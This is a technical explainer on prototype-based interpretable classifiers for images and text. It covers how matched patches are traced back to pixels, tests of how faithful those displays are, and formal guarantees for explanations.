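The radius of the ball needs tuning. In one experiment with a small initial radius, only 61 of 202 prototypes contained any training patch. The network has to drop empty prototypes because it can't display them, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a slightly larger radius, 188 prototypes remained and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. Balls that are too large contain patches that have little in common.

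Replacing points with balls hardly changed ProtoPNet's accuracy (77.9% instead of 78.0% with VGG19, and 80.7% instead of 80.1% with DenseNet161). To test the displays, Ma and colleagues showed people the explanations for a network's two highest-scoring classes and asked them which class the network had predicted. People were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only ten pictures, and even with ProtoConcepts people were wrong more than a third of the time. Viewers have to work out for themselves what the patches in a row share, as Elhadri and colleagues also note.

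### Trees and sparse scores

Using ten prototypes per class is arbitrary and produces duplicates. In the ProtoPNet that Nauta and colleagues trained, 63 pairs of prototypes from the same species were identical, presumably because both prototypes in each pair had moved to the same training patch. When several species share a part, each species also needs its own prototype for it. Later designs therefore let classes share prototypes, and two of these designs also changed how matches determine the label.

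ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced in 2021, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. A picture goes down one branch if it contains a good match and down the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. Ma and colleagues list a ProtoTree with 202 prototypes that identified 82.2% of the birds correctly. ProtoPool, another network with shared prototypes, reached 85.5% with the same number of prototypes and the same underlying network.

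A tree gives the viewer a short sequence to follow. In a balanced tree with about 200 leaves, a picture passes about eight branching points, whereas ProtoPNet computes 2,000 similarities. But part of the explanation is now that the picture lacks certain prototypes. The absence of a red crest can be a good reason to rule out a cardinal, but the viewer has no patch of the new picture to compare with the stored crest. A single bad match can also send the picture down the wrong branch, while in a sum the other matches may outweigh it. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, a ProtoTree gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that people might not find similar at all.

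PIP-Net, from 2023, keeps the sum but with far fewer terms. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each number in a cell's vector stands for one prototype, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. If a cell gives 0.9 to a prototype for striped wings, the other prototypes split the remaining 0.1. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest share found in any cell. It then computes the class scores with weights that can't be negative and are mostly zero, so only a few prototypes count towards each class.

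Since no weight is negative, a match can only raise a score. If no prototype gets a large share anywhere, all the scores stay low, and the network can leave the image unclassified. This might happen with a bird of an unknown species, whereas ProtoPNet would still assign it to the nearest of its 200 species.

A prototype in PIP-Net is a position in the vector rather than a stored patch, so an analyst has to illustrate it with the training patches that give it the largest shares. These patches may look more uniform than the rest, as the top examples of a sparse autoencoder's feature may.

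### Learned regions instead of cells

All these networks compare cells of a fixed grid, which rarely match the parts of an object. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCMNet, a network that learns the regions instead. It divides each position of a finer map among a fixed number of parts and a remainder for everything else. It learns this division from class labels alone, and training encourages each part to cover similar content in different pictures.

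The network then averages the activations within each part. For every class and part, it clusters these averages over the training pictures and stores the centre of each cluster. For a car's headlight, for example, one cluster might contain round lights and another rectangular ones. The network computes a new picture's similarity to each centre and uses a sparse set of weights to convert the similarities into class scores. On 196 car models, it stored 3,092 centres, about 16 per class.

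PCMNet classified 85.1% of the bird pictures correctly, more than the ProtoPNet and PIP-Net it was compared with and about as many as ProtoViT, a part-prototype network based on a vision transformer (85.3%). Alehdaghi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the concepts that contributed most to a prediction:

| Network | Accuracy on birds | Drop without top concept | Drop without top five |
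|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 81.5% | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| PCMNet | 85.1% | 54.3 | 89.8 |

They treat a large drop as a sign of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. But the drop also depends on how a network spreads its evidence. ProtoPNet's score is by design a sum over prototypes, so removing one of ten good matches should have little effect even if the explanation is entirely accurate. The middle column shows that PCMNet often relies on a single concept, which makes its explanations usefully shorter but not more accurate. With five concepts removed, PCMNet and PIP-Net are level.

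In another test, Alehdaghi and colleagues covered a rectangle around the most active concept. With 30% of the picture covered, PCMNet was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the models it was compared with. They attribute this to PCMNet's more varied concepts. Its larger regions may also help, because a rectangle that hides all of a small patch may leave part of a larger region visible.

The explanation also has a gap. PCMNet adds activations from the remainder, the area outside the learned parts, directly to the class scores:

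$$o = W_1^\top z + W_2^\top g + b$$

The vector $z$ holds the similarities to the stored centres and $g$ holds the activations from the remainder. Alehdaghi and colleagues include $g$ so that the network can use details specific to one class. A viewer who sees only the concepts therefore doesn't see everything that entered the score. ProtoPNet's list of 2,000 similarities would, in principle, contain everything that entered its score.

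### How many similarities guarantee a prediction

A list of 2,000 similarities is too long to read, so later networks based on Chen and colleagues' work usually display only a few of the strongest matches. According to Soria and colleagues, the original recommendation was to show as many matches as the class has prototypes. One can determine precisely whether those matches are enough to account for the prediction.

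An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that the model would give the same label to every input for which those facts hold. Traditional versions use facts about pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) sets out abductive latent explanations, which use facts about activations, such as "the best match for the cardinal's crest has a similarity of 2.40". An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any of its facts would mean the label is no longer guaranteed.

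In the earlier cardinal example, suppose the viewer sees only the strongest match, the crest with 2.40 points, and knows that all other similarities are lower. The cardinal's score is then at least 2.40, but the blue jay's two prototypes could each have a similarity of almost 2.40, for a total of almost 4.80. The crest alone therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction. If the viewer also sees the cardinal's wing, with 0.69 points, the cardinal has 3.09. The blue jay's prototypes must then both be below 0.69, which limits its score to 1.38, so these two matches guarantee the prediction.

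Soria and colleagues applied this procedure to trained networks. They added the next-strongest match to the list until no other class could win. For the 200 species of birds, these were the average numbers of prototypes needed:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 (± 218) |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 (± 44) |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 (± 38) |

A list of ten prototypes would be too short to explain how ProtoPNet classifies most pictures. The strongest matches needn't all belong to the winning class, since related species have similar heads and wings. Almost every prototype also has a small influence on every class. If a list leaves out 1,990 prototypes, each with a similarity of up to 1 and a weight 0.01 higher for one class than for another, together they could shift the gap between the two classes' scores by up to 19.9 points. PIP-Net needs a shorter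 list because most of its weights are exactly zero.

Distances between prototypes can rule out some possibilities. If a cell is at a distance of 1 from the cardinal's crest, and that prototype is at a distance of 5 from the blue jay's crest, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from the blue jay's crest. A strong match with one crest therefore rules out a strong match with the other in the same cell, so an explanation doesn't have to list this separately. Soria and colleagues also used this kind of reasoning, but the resulting explanations have to cover every cell of the grid and so contain at least 49 facts. For ProtoPNet on birds, the more refined of two such methods listed an average of 1,349 pairs of cells and prototypes and took about 41 minutes per picture, compared with one second for the simple list.

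The figure of 314 comes from a guarantee that has to hold for every combination of similarities the listed facts allow, including many that no photograph would produce. It isn't a count of the patches ProtoPNet used in any ordinary sense, and a shorter list might be enough for all real birds. The top ten patches accurately show where the winning species got its most conspicuous support, but they can't establish why it won, because the outcome also depends on hundreds of weaker matches that the display leaves out. Showing all of them would give the viewer the guarantee, but the explanation would be too long for a person to take in. Soria and colleagues point out that removing redundant prototypes would shorten the lists, but they tested the networks without that step.

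### Why few people use these networks

Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 published in leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images. The number of papers grew until 2023 and then declined, which may partly reflect how they searched, though they also suggest that difficult open problems have slowed research. They conclude that part-prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary classifiers after training.

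Training these networks takes several stages and careful tuning of many settings. Two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, so an explanation may depend partly on chance. Most of the networks start from models trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of the explanations, and tests with specialists on real tasks are rare because they are expensive.

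The main problem they identify is that many prototypes show background, and that rectangular patches often contain several things at once. In one study of house prices, the patches from street views covered so much that a viewer couldn't tell which feature of the neighbourhood had mattered. LucidPPN, a newer network, separates colour from shape and texture, so the viewer knows when a match rests on colour, but it does not separate shape from texture.

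Still, because the score passes through the prototypes, people can find and correct shortcuts the model has learned. A PIP-Net trained to recognise malignant skin lesions learned a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. A person can spot this shortcut by looking at the prototype. ProtoPDebug lets users flag such a prototype, and further training then discourages the network from learning it again. Flagging works best when a prototype stands for one thing. If a prototype responds to both a coloured patch and the smooth edge of a benign mole, the user must either keep the shortcut or lose the evidence from the mole's edge.

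## How a match inside the network is traced back to pixels

A user can flag a misleading prototype only if the patch on the screen is the one the network matched. The network matches a prototype to a cell of its grid, and a separate step then draws a box on the photograph to show the matching patch. The box doesn't affect the score, so it could be in the wrong place on every picture without lowering the network's accuracy.

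### From a cell to a box

Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels if the image is 224 pixels wide and high, but its activations usually depend on a much larger area, called the receptive field. In a stack of 3 by 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 by 5 and one in the third on 7 by 7. The receptive field grows faster after layers that shrink the grid. Once the grid's width and height have been halved four times, each further 3 by 3 layer widens the receptive field by 32 pixels instead of two.

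Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated the average receptive field for the networks used in earlier work on part prototypes. For most of these networks, it covered the entire image. The smallest, for VGG19, covered about 70% of the image.

ProtoPNet draws a box around the top 5% of the enlarged similarity map. That map has 50,176 values, but they are all smoothly interpolated from 49 similarities, so the enlargement makes the location look sharper without making it more accurate. The map's soft outlines may look like a measurement of each pixel, and Carmichael and colleagues worry that non-experts will read them that way.

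The display also assumes that a cell's position in the grid matches the position of the pixels that determined its activations. This is a reasonable first guess because convolutional layers tend to keep positions in order, but nothing in the training requires it. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, the classifier would work as well as before, because ProtoPNet's score ignores position, but the display would mark the lower left corner of the image when the matching head was in the upper right.

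A more ordinary failure occurs when two distant cells match almost equally well. If a prototype fits both the head and the tail of a bird, the top 5% of pixels may be split between them, and the rectangle around both could contain the whole bird. ProtoTree avoids this by keeping only the best-matching cell before enlarging the map. This makes the box tighter, but it still doesn't account for the receptive field. According to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), ProtoPNet's code computes receptive fields but never uses them.

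The box may be right even if the receptive field is large. Pixels in the middle of the field usually have more routes to the cell than those at its edge, so a cell that could depend on the whole photograph may in practice depend on a small area. To find out which pixels matter, researchers have to change them and see how the match changes.

### Changing pixels outside the box

If the box contained everything that mattered for a match, changing pixels outside it would not change the similarity. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on the usual bird photographs. For each photograph, they found the prototype with the strongest match and drew its box around the top 10% of pixels instead of the top 5%, which should make the test easier to pass. They then changed only the pixels outside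 the box, in 40 small steps, each in the direction that lowered the similarity most.

These are the results for four networks, including TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet that measures similarity by projecting a cell's activations onto the prototype rather than by distance:

| Network | Fall in similarity | Change in box position | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
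| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The change in position is 100% minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where the overlap is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are squares 70 pixels wide, a 24% change is a sideways shift of about 10 pixels. An average of 24% could come from many small shifts or from a few boxes that moved to another part of the bird.

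ProtoPNet's strongest match lost almost a quarter of its similarity although nothing in the box had changed, so pixels outside the box can affect the match. The test doesn't show how much those pixels contributed to the match in the original photograph, because the changes came from a search for the worst case. TesNet's strongest match hardly weakened, but the model's accuracy still fell by almost six points, presumably because the same changes disturbed other prototypes.

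Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's way of measuring similarity makes it less sensitive. It did about as well in the test when they removed the special terms from its training. Replacing ResNet34 with VGG16 in ProtoPNet also reduced the fall in similarity, from 23.7% to 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG16's smaller receptive field.

### Moving the match from the head to the stomach

In an earlier experiment, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, 2021) made ProtoPNet locate a bird's head on its stomach. They started with a photograph in which a head prototype matched the head, then changed pixels in the relevant places until the prototype matched the stomach more strongly. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a person would hardly notice the difference. In the examples they show, the network still classified the species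 correctly.

They repeated this for 200 correctly classified photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes in each. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet18 and in 93.0% with ResNet34. The share of individual prototypes that moved may be lower, since a photograph counted as a success if only one of its five moved.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with this kind of noise, which cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet34, a drop few users would accept in exchange for a better explanation.

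This experiment reveals a different weakness from the one that Sacha and colleagues measured. The box on the stomach may be in the right place, because the altered pixels there produced the match. The display is still misleading, and a more accurate box would not help, because the network matches the stomach to a head even though it doesn't look like one to a person.

Their second experiment shows that this can happen without an attack. They saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint blocky traces. A ProtoPNet based on ResNet34 then identified 82.1% of the test birds when the same species were compressed again, but only 46.1% when all the pictures were clean. The similarity scores of the best matches also dropped sharply in the clean pictures. The network had learned to use the compression traces, yet the display showed ordinary patches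 of birds. When they instead randomly compressed pictures of all species during training, accuracy on clean pictures recovered to 77.7% and the similarity scores became more stable, but the problem didn't disappear.

### Tracing a score back through the layers

Instead of enlarging the grid, an analyst can ask which pixels produced the similarity in the winning cell. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with that score and divides it among the activations of the layer before, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, the relevance $R_i$ of an activation $a_i$ is

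$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and its value comes from two activations that contributed 3 and 1. They receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, so 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Prototypical relevance propagation, which Gautam and colleagues developed for part-prototype networks, adds a rule for the step that computes the similarity.

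SmoothGrad, a simpler alternative, calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score and averages the result over several noisy copies of the photograph. Both methods use the network's weights, so they would trace the swapped rows and columns in the earlier example back to the right pixels.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the two methods with the enlarged map. For each match, they deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest, up to 2% of the picture, and measured the similarity in the same cell. If a method has found the right pixels, the similarity should fall quickly. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained, calculated from the areas under their curves for test pictures:

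| Network and pictures | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, full bird photographs | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

For ProtoTree, deleting the pixels that the enlarged map ranked highest made almost no difference, so most of them were the wrong pixels. The methods' results differed less on images cropped to the bird, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even a misplaced patch is likely to land on it.

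The choice of method can change what a network seems to rely on. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its highest-ranked pixels lay on the bird. With the enlarged map, which was ProtoTree's original display, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test pictures were background, so a viewer might have concluded that the network compared branches. With relevance propagation, both figures fell to 0.5%, which is a single prototype.

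Some of the background prototypes that people commonly complain about may therefore be errors in how prototypes are displayed. Others seem to be real, since relevance propagation still placed 10% of prototypes and 16.6% of test patches on the background for ProtoPNet with VGG19. A low background count doesn't by itself show that a method is right, because a program that always highlighted the bird would get a perfect score without examining the network. The count is convincing here because the deletion test supports the same conclusion.

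Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the picture and measured how much the similarity to a prototype fell. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, it fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the picture had been deleted. That 2% is about the area of one grid cell, although the receptive field is far larger. For ProtoTree, the same drop required deleting about 7%. The researchers take these percentages as estimates of the area that effectively determines a match, but they may be too small. Deleting a bird's eye could ruin a match with its head even if the match also depends on the beak and the surrounding feathers.

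Carmichael and colleagues got less favourable results for relevance propagation with the reverse test. They started with an image of random pixels, restored the original pixels in order of rank, and recorded how many it took to recover the original similarity. With ResNet18, relevance propagation needed 25.4% of the pixels and the enlarged map needed 96.8%. With ResNet50, relevance propagation needed all the pixels, compared with 97.8% for the enlarged map, and the similarity also rose more slowly.

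The two teams trained different networks, and Carmichael and colleagues took the activations from earlier layers. Restoring pixels to a random image also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, whereas deleting 2% of the pixels leaves most of a photograph intact. So relevance propagation probably finds the most important pixels better than enlargement does in many networks, but an analyst should check it with a deletion test on the network in question before relying on it.

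### Limiting what a cell can depend on

In PixPNet, the network that Carmichael and colleagues propose, the architecture determines which pixels a match is traced back to. Their algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of every cell, and they take activations from layers where this field is still fairly small. The display shows the whole receptive field of the matching cell. In a heatmap, each pixel gets the highest similarity among the cells whose receptive fields contain it, so the map has hard rectangular edges instead of smooth gradients.

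This gives a guarantee that relevance propagation can't. Pixels outside the displayed region have no connection to the cell, so the attack by Sacha and colleagues could not lower its similarity at all. The drawback is that a smaller region costs accuracy. These are some of the versions trained on full photographs of birds:

| Underlying network | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
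| VGG11, earlier layer | 8.3% of the image | 72.9% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG13, later layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a receptive field of 8.3% is a square about 65 pixels wide, which might hold a bird's head. At 52.5%, the square is about 162 pixels wide and could hold most of the bird. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly locates object parts, but their most accurate version has a receptive field of 100%, so it cannot guarantee that a match comes from any particular part of the image. Only the versions with small receptive fields support the claim, and they are between five and nine percentage points less accurate than the ResNeXt version.

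In the test with restored pixels, the new maps beat the enlarged ones for all ten versions of the network. With the earlier layer of VGG16, the similarity recovered after 7.0% of the pixels were restored, compared with 35.5% for the enlarged maps. The new maps are therefore more faithful, although they look cruder. They still don't show which pixels inside the region mattered. A network with small receptive fields could also still match a stomach with a head after small changes to the stomach.

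Sacha and colleagues tried to reach the same goal through training. Their method runs each picture through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside a prototype's most active region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training pictures to teach the network not to depend on distant context. With both measures, the fall in ProtoPNet's similarity under attack shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 76.5%. The extra pass lengthened training by about 40%.

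Covering rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% for birds and raised accuracy to 78.6%. For cars, it only reduced the fall from 28.4% to 28.3%. With both covering and the penalty, ProtoPool's fall only shrank from 11.2% to 8.4%. The training changes the network to make the usual box more faithful, so it can't correct the display for a network already in use. It also doesn't guarantee a faithful box, since the penalty discourages the use of distant pixels but doesn't prevent it.

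### Heatmaps for a single concept

Concepts found by factorisation need a location too, because a crop that contains both blade and wood doesn't show where the "blade" concept is. CRAFT computes a separate heatmap for each concept. It has to find out how the amount of a concept, $u$, changes when a pixel $x$ changes. The pixel affects the activations $a$, and these affect the amount:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

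Ordinary differentiation through the network gives the second factor. The first is harder to compute, because $u$ comes from a search for the best non-negative amounts. In the earlier chain-saw example, the concept vectors were (1, 0, 1) for "blade" and (0, 2, 0) for "trunk", and the best amount of blade is the average of the first and third activations. If brightening a pixel raises the first activation by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the amount of blade rises by 0.1.

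Real concept vectors overlap, so there is no such simple formula. Fel and colleagues therefore use implicit differentiation, which derives the first factor from the conditions that the best amounts must satisfy, without retracing every step of the search. Solving the equations without the ban on negative amounts, a more obvious shortcut, would give the derivatives of a different factorisation.

The calculation ensures that the heatmap explains the amount of blade rather than the score for "chain saw". How precisely it locates the blade depends on the heatmap method used. For the chain saw example, Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights the cells of a grid of activations and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The enlargement gives the concept heatmap the same problem as ProtoPNet's box. CRAFT also works with methods that don't need enlargement, which either assign values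 to individual pixels or mask parts of the picture and recompute the amounts. Fel and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output, but that doesn't measure whether the heatmaps are in the right place.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the class score and passes relevance back only through the units that stand for one concept. The resulting heatmap shows where that concept contributed to the prediction, which may be a smaller area than where the concept was active.

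The method also changes which examples the viewer sees. Suppose a unit for stripes has an activation of 10 in a photograph of a deckchair but adds only 1 point to the predicted class's score. In a photograph of a zebra, its activation is 4 but it adds 3 points. The method sorts examples by contribution, so it shows the zebra first, whereas sorting by activation would put the deckchair first. It then crops each example to the region involved and hides pixels with little relevance.

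The zebra is the better example for a viewer who wants to know what the classifier used. But the row shows only the top-ranked examples, so it may look more uniform than the inputs the unit usually responds to. And since the crop follows the relevance values, errors in the propagation will remove the pixels that could have revealed those errors.

### Masking one patch at a time

Occlusion changes the picture and runs the network again, so it avoids assumptions about how positions pass through the layers. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses occlusion in a method called FLUENT, which explains a classification with rules written by experts. One such rule is that a bumble bee has a fuzzy body but no dense hair on its hind legs. A separate predictor for each concept estimates whether it is present.

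To show the user what a concept looks like, FLUENT divides the picture into a grid of patches and blacks out one patch at a time. It then displays the patch whose removal gives the lowest score:

$$(a^*, b^*) = \underset{a,b}{\arg\min} \; \phi_c\left(x^{(a,b)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the predictor for concept $c$, and $x^{(a,b)}$ is the picture with the patch in row $a$ and column $b$ blacked out. If the rule requires a concept to be absent, FLUENT looks for a similar picture that contains it and runs the same search on that picture.

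The patch shows what mattered to the concept predictor, which may not be what mattered to the classifier that chose the label, so Mirhaji and colleagues don't claim to reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. They warn that the result depends on patch size and doesn't prove that the concept is present. They did not measure how accurate the locations are.

A search for a single patch works best when the evidence is in one place. Suppose a bee carries pollen on both hind legs, and either leg is enough for a "pollen" score of 0.95. Blacking out one leg leaves the score at 0.95 because the other is still visible. If blacking out a flower in the background lowers the score to 0.94, FLUENT displays the flower. The search never removes both legs at once, even though together they might account for nearly the whole score.

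Spread-out evidence causes a similar problem. A fuzzy body may cover a dozen patches, and removing any one of them might lower the score by only 0.01 or 0.02. The formula still returns exactly one patch, perhaps one at the edge of the wing where the black square happened to disturb the predictor most. The viewer sees only a highlighted square and can't tell whether removing it lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.10 or only to 0.93.

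Showing the size of the drop would at least reveal that a patch made little difference. To find the two legs, the program would have to remove patches in combination. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 single patches but 1,176 pairs and 18,424 groups of three, so a complete search soon requires a lot of computation. It is more practical to sample combinations, as Sun and colleagues did to estimate Shapley values for segments, and this gives each leg some of the credit.

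Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that SAM 3 might improve the locations, though they say its effect would have to be measured. SAM 3 could replace the black square with a precise outline of the pollen. But it would draw that outline by recognizing pollen itself, so the outline would look the same even if the concept predictor had responded to the flower instead.

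## Parts of texts and time series

In a text or recording, the counterpart of an image patch is a sub-sequence, a run of consecutive words, tokens or time steps. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) Cutting out a sub-sequence is in some ways easier than cutting out a patch. Text models accept inputs of different lengths, so a sentence cut from a review does not need to be stretched or filled in with grey, and punctuation already marks many of the boundaries.

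Cutting a phrase out of a text can change its meaning. "Good" cut from "not good" means the opposite of what the writer said, whereas a cat's ear cropped from a photograph is still a cat's ear. The words that determine a phrase's meaning may also be far from it. "I laughed from start to finish" is praise in a review of a comedy but a complaint in a review of a horror film, and the review may have named the genre several paragraphs earlier.

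Elhadri and colleagues describe defining a prototype for text or sensor data as an open problem. Of the 53 papers in their review, two deal with text, four with other sequences and one with sound. They mention a proposal from linguistics that a prototype should be an affirmative statement with an active verb. Such prototypes would be easy to read, but the rule would exclude sentences like "there was no character development", which are common in negative reviews.

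### Reviews with words removed

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced ProSeNet (prototype sequence network), which classifies a text by comparing it with stored training texts. It cuts only the stored texts. A recurrent network, which reads one word after another and keeps a running summary, turns the entire new text into a single vector $e$. Its similarity to prototype $p_i$ is

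$$a_i = \exp\left(-\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Each class score is a sum of these similarities, multiplied by weights that can't be negative.

In one example, the new review is "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". Its similarity to the prototype "good food but worst service" is 0.69, and that prototype has a weight of 2.1 for "negative", so it adds 1.45 points to the negative score. Its similarity to the prototype "service is really slow" is 0.30, and that prototype has a weight of 1.1, so it adds 0.33.

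Stored reviews often contain words that make no difference, so ProSeNet looks for a shorter version that produces nearly the same vector. A review of 25 words has more than 33 million possible shortened versions, too many to try for every training review. ProSeNet instead starts with the three training reviews closest to the prototype, tries removing each word in turn, keeps the three best results and repeats. This shortened the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words on restaurant reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids on protein sequences. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either case.

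The words that remain don't have to be consecutive. One negative prototype kept "pizza is good but", "won't", "slow" and "not", and dropped "extremely", "delivery" and other words. The "but" probably matters most, because the reviews closest to this prototype also start with praise and then turn to criticism, and few of them are about pizza. A method that stored only short runs of words might have kept "pizza is good" without the turn to criticism.

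ProSeNet prints the kept words in capitals and the rest of the review in lower case, so the reader sees the part inside the whole example. The network also stores the vector of the shortened version, so the capitalized words are the ones it compares with a new review. But the encoder learned from complete reviews, so a list of leftover words is unusual input for it, as an image segment on a grey background is for an image classifier. ProSeNet marks nothing in the new review, so the reader has to work out which of its words produced the match.

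Prototypes barely reduce accuracy. ProSeNet was 95.5% accurate at telling whether restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words were positive, compared with 95.6% for the same kind of network without prototypes. This is a fairly easy test, because reviews this short rarely contain a distant sentence that changes the meaning.

Ming and colleagues also asked people recruited online which of three prototypes expressed the sentiment most similar to a given review. One was the network's best match and the other two were random. When questions that most people answered with "none of the above" are left out, the network's match was the most popular answer 61.8% of the time. Individuals agreed with the most popular answer 66.7% of the time, though their own votes had helped to decide it. After the researchers revised the prototypes with human feedback, the network's figure rose to 68.2%. The test had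 only 70 questions, so this gain amounts to four or five of them.

### Sentences as sums of concepts

ProSeNet has to be trained from the start, whereas in *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) explained an existing text classifier. They adapted CRAFT by replacing its random crops with full texts, sentences of at least six words, or clauses. They rejected single words and pairs of words because these are usually too vague to explain anything.

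COCKATIEL runs each piece through the classifier separately, records its activations near the output and uses non-negative factorisation to describe them as a sum of concepts. It ranks the concepts with the same Sobol indices as CRAFT. To show what a concept stands for, it masks one word of a sentence at a time and measures how much the concept decreases. If masking "dull" reduces the amount of a concept in a sentence from 3 units to 1, the influence of "dull" is 2. The reader sees the sentences with more influential words in stronger colours.

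A patch sets both how much the reader sees and what is marked as important. Colouring words in a sentence separates these choices, because the sentence is long enough to mean something and the colours show which words mattered. In a sentence with "not good", masking "not" would turn criticism into praise, so the method should colour "not" as well. But masking one word at a time can miss repeated evidence, such as "dull, tedious and boring", just as masking one patch at a time can miss the pollen on a bee's two legs.

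Jourdan and colleagues tested the concepts on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier, a RoBERTa language model, had learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. For each aspect, the researchers picked the concept that best matched the marked passages. These concepts had an average F1 score of 47.0%, compared with 40.9% for ConRAT, an earlier network that learns its concepts during training.

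The gain came from covering more of the marked text. COCKATIEL found 58.4% of it and ConRAT 39.7%, but a smaller share of what COCKATIEL highlighted was correct (40.6%, compared with 43.8% for ConRAT). Results also varied by aspect, from 69.4% for appearance to 32.4% for palate, where the two methods tied. The researchers chose the concepts on the same reviews they used for scoring, which inflates the result. They also point out that a concept can match "aroma" well without being important to the classifier.

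To test the importance ranking, Jourdan and colleagues removed or added concepts in IMDB film reviews in order of their Sobol index. The model's output changed faster than with a random order and much faster than with the reverse order. As with CRAFT, the index is calculated by shrinking concepts, so the ranking had an advantage in this test. They did not test whether the explanations help people predict the model's output.

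They also report that a weaker recurrent classifier produced poor explanations, and they reason that a model that predicts badly must use bad concepts. If so, an unclear set of sentences might accurately reflect the model's bad concepts, but it would look the same if the explanation method had failed.

### Matching a few words at a time

ProtoLens, which Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, present, comes closest to a part-prototype network for text. It cuts a document into overlapping windows of a few words, encodes each window and compares it with each prototype. From these similarities, a small additional network estimates where in the document the best match lies and how far it extends. The weight of position $x$ is then

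$$m(x) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{R + \sigma - |\mu - x|}{R},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the match, $\sigma$ sets its width and $R$ sets how gradually it fades. With a centre of 20, a width of 2 and $R = 4$, positions 18 to 22 count fully, position 24 counts half and position 26 doesn't count at all. The network encodes the selected words again, compares the result with the prototype and adds up the weighted similarities of all prototypes.

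A prototype is a vector, so ProtoLens has to display readable text in its place. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of the three sentences most similar to it in a pool of typical training sentences. The reader sees those three sentences next to the words selected from the new document, with their similarity and weight.

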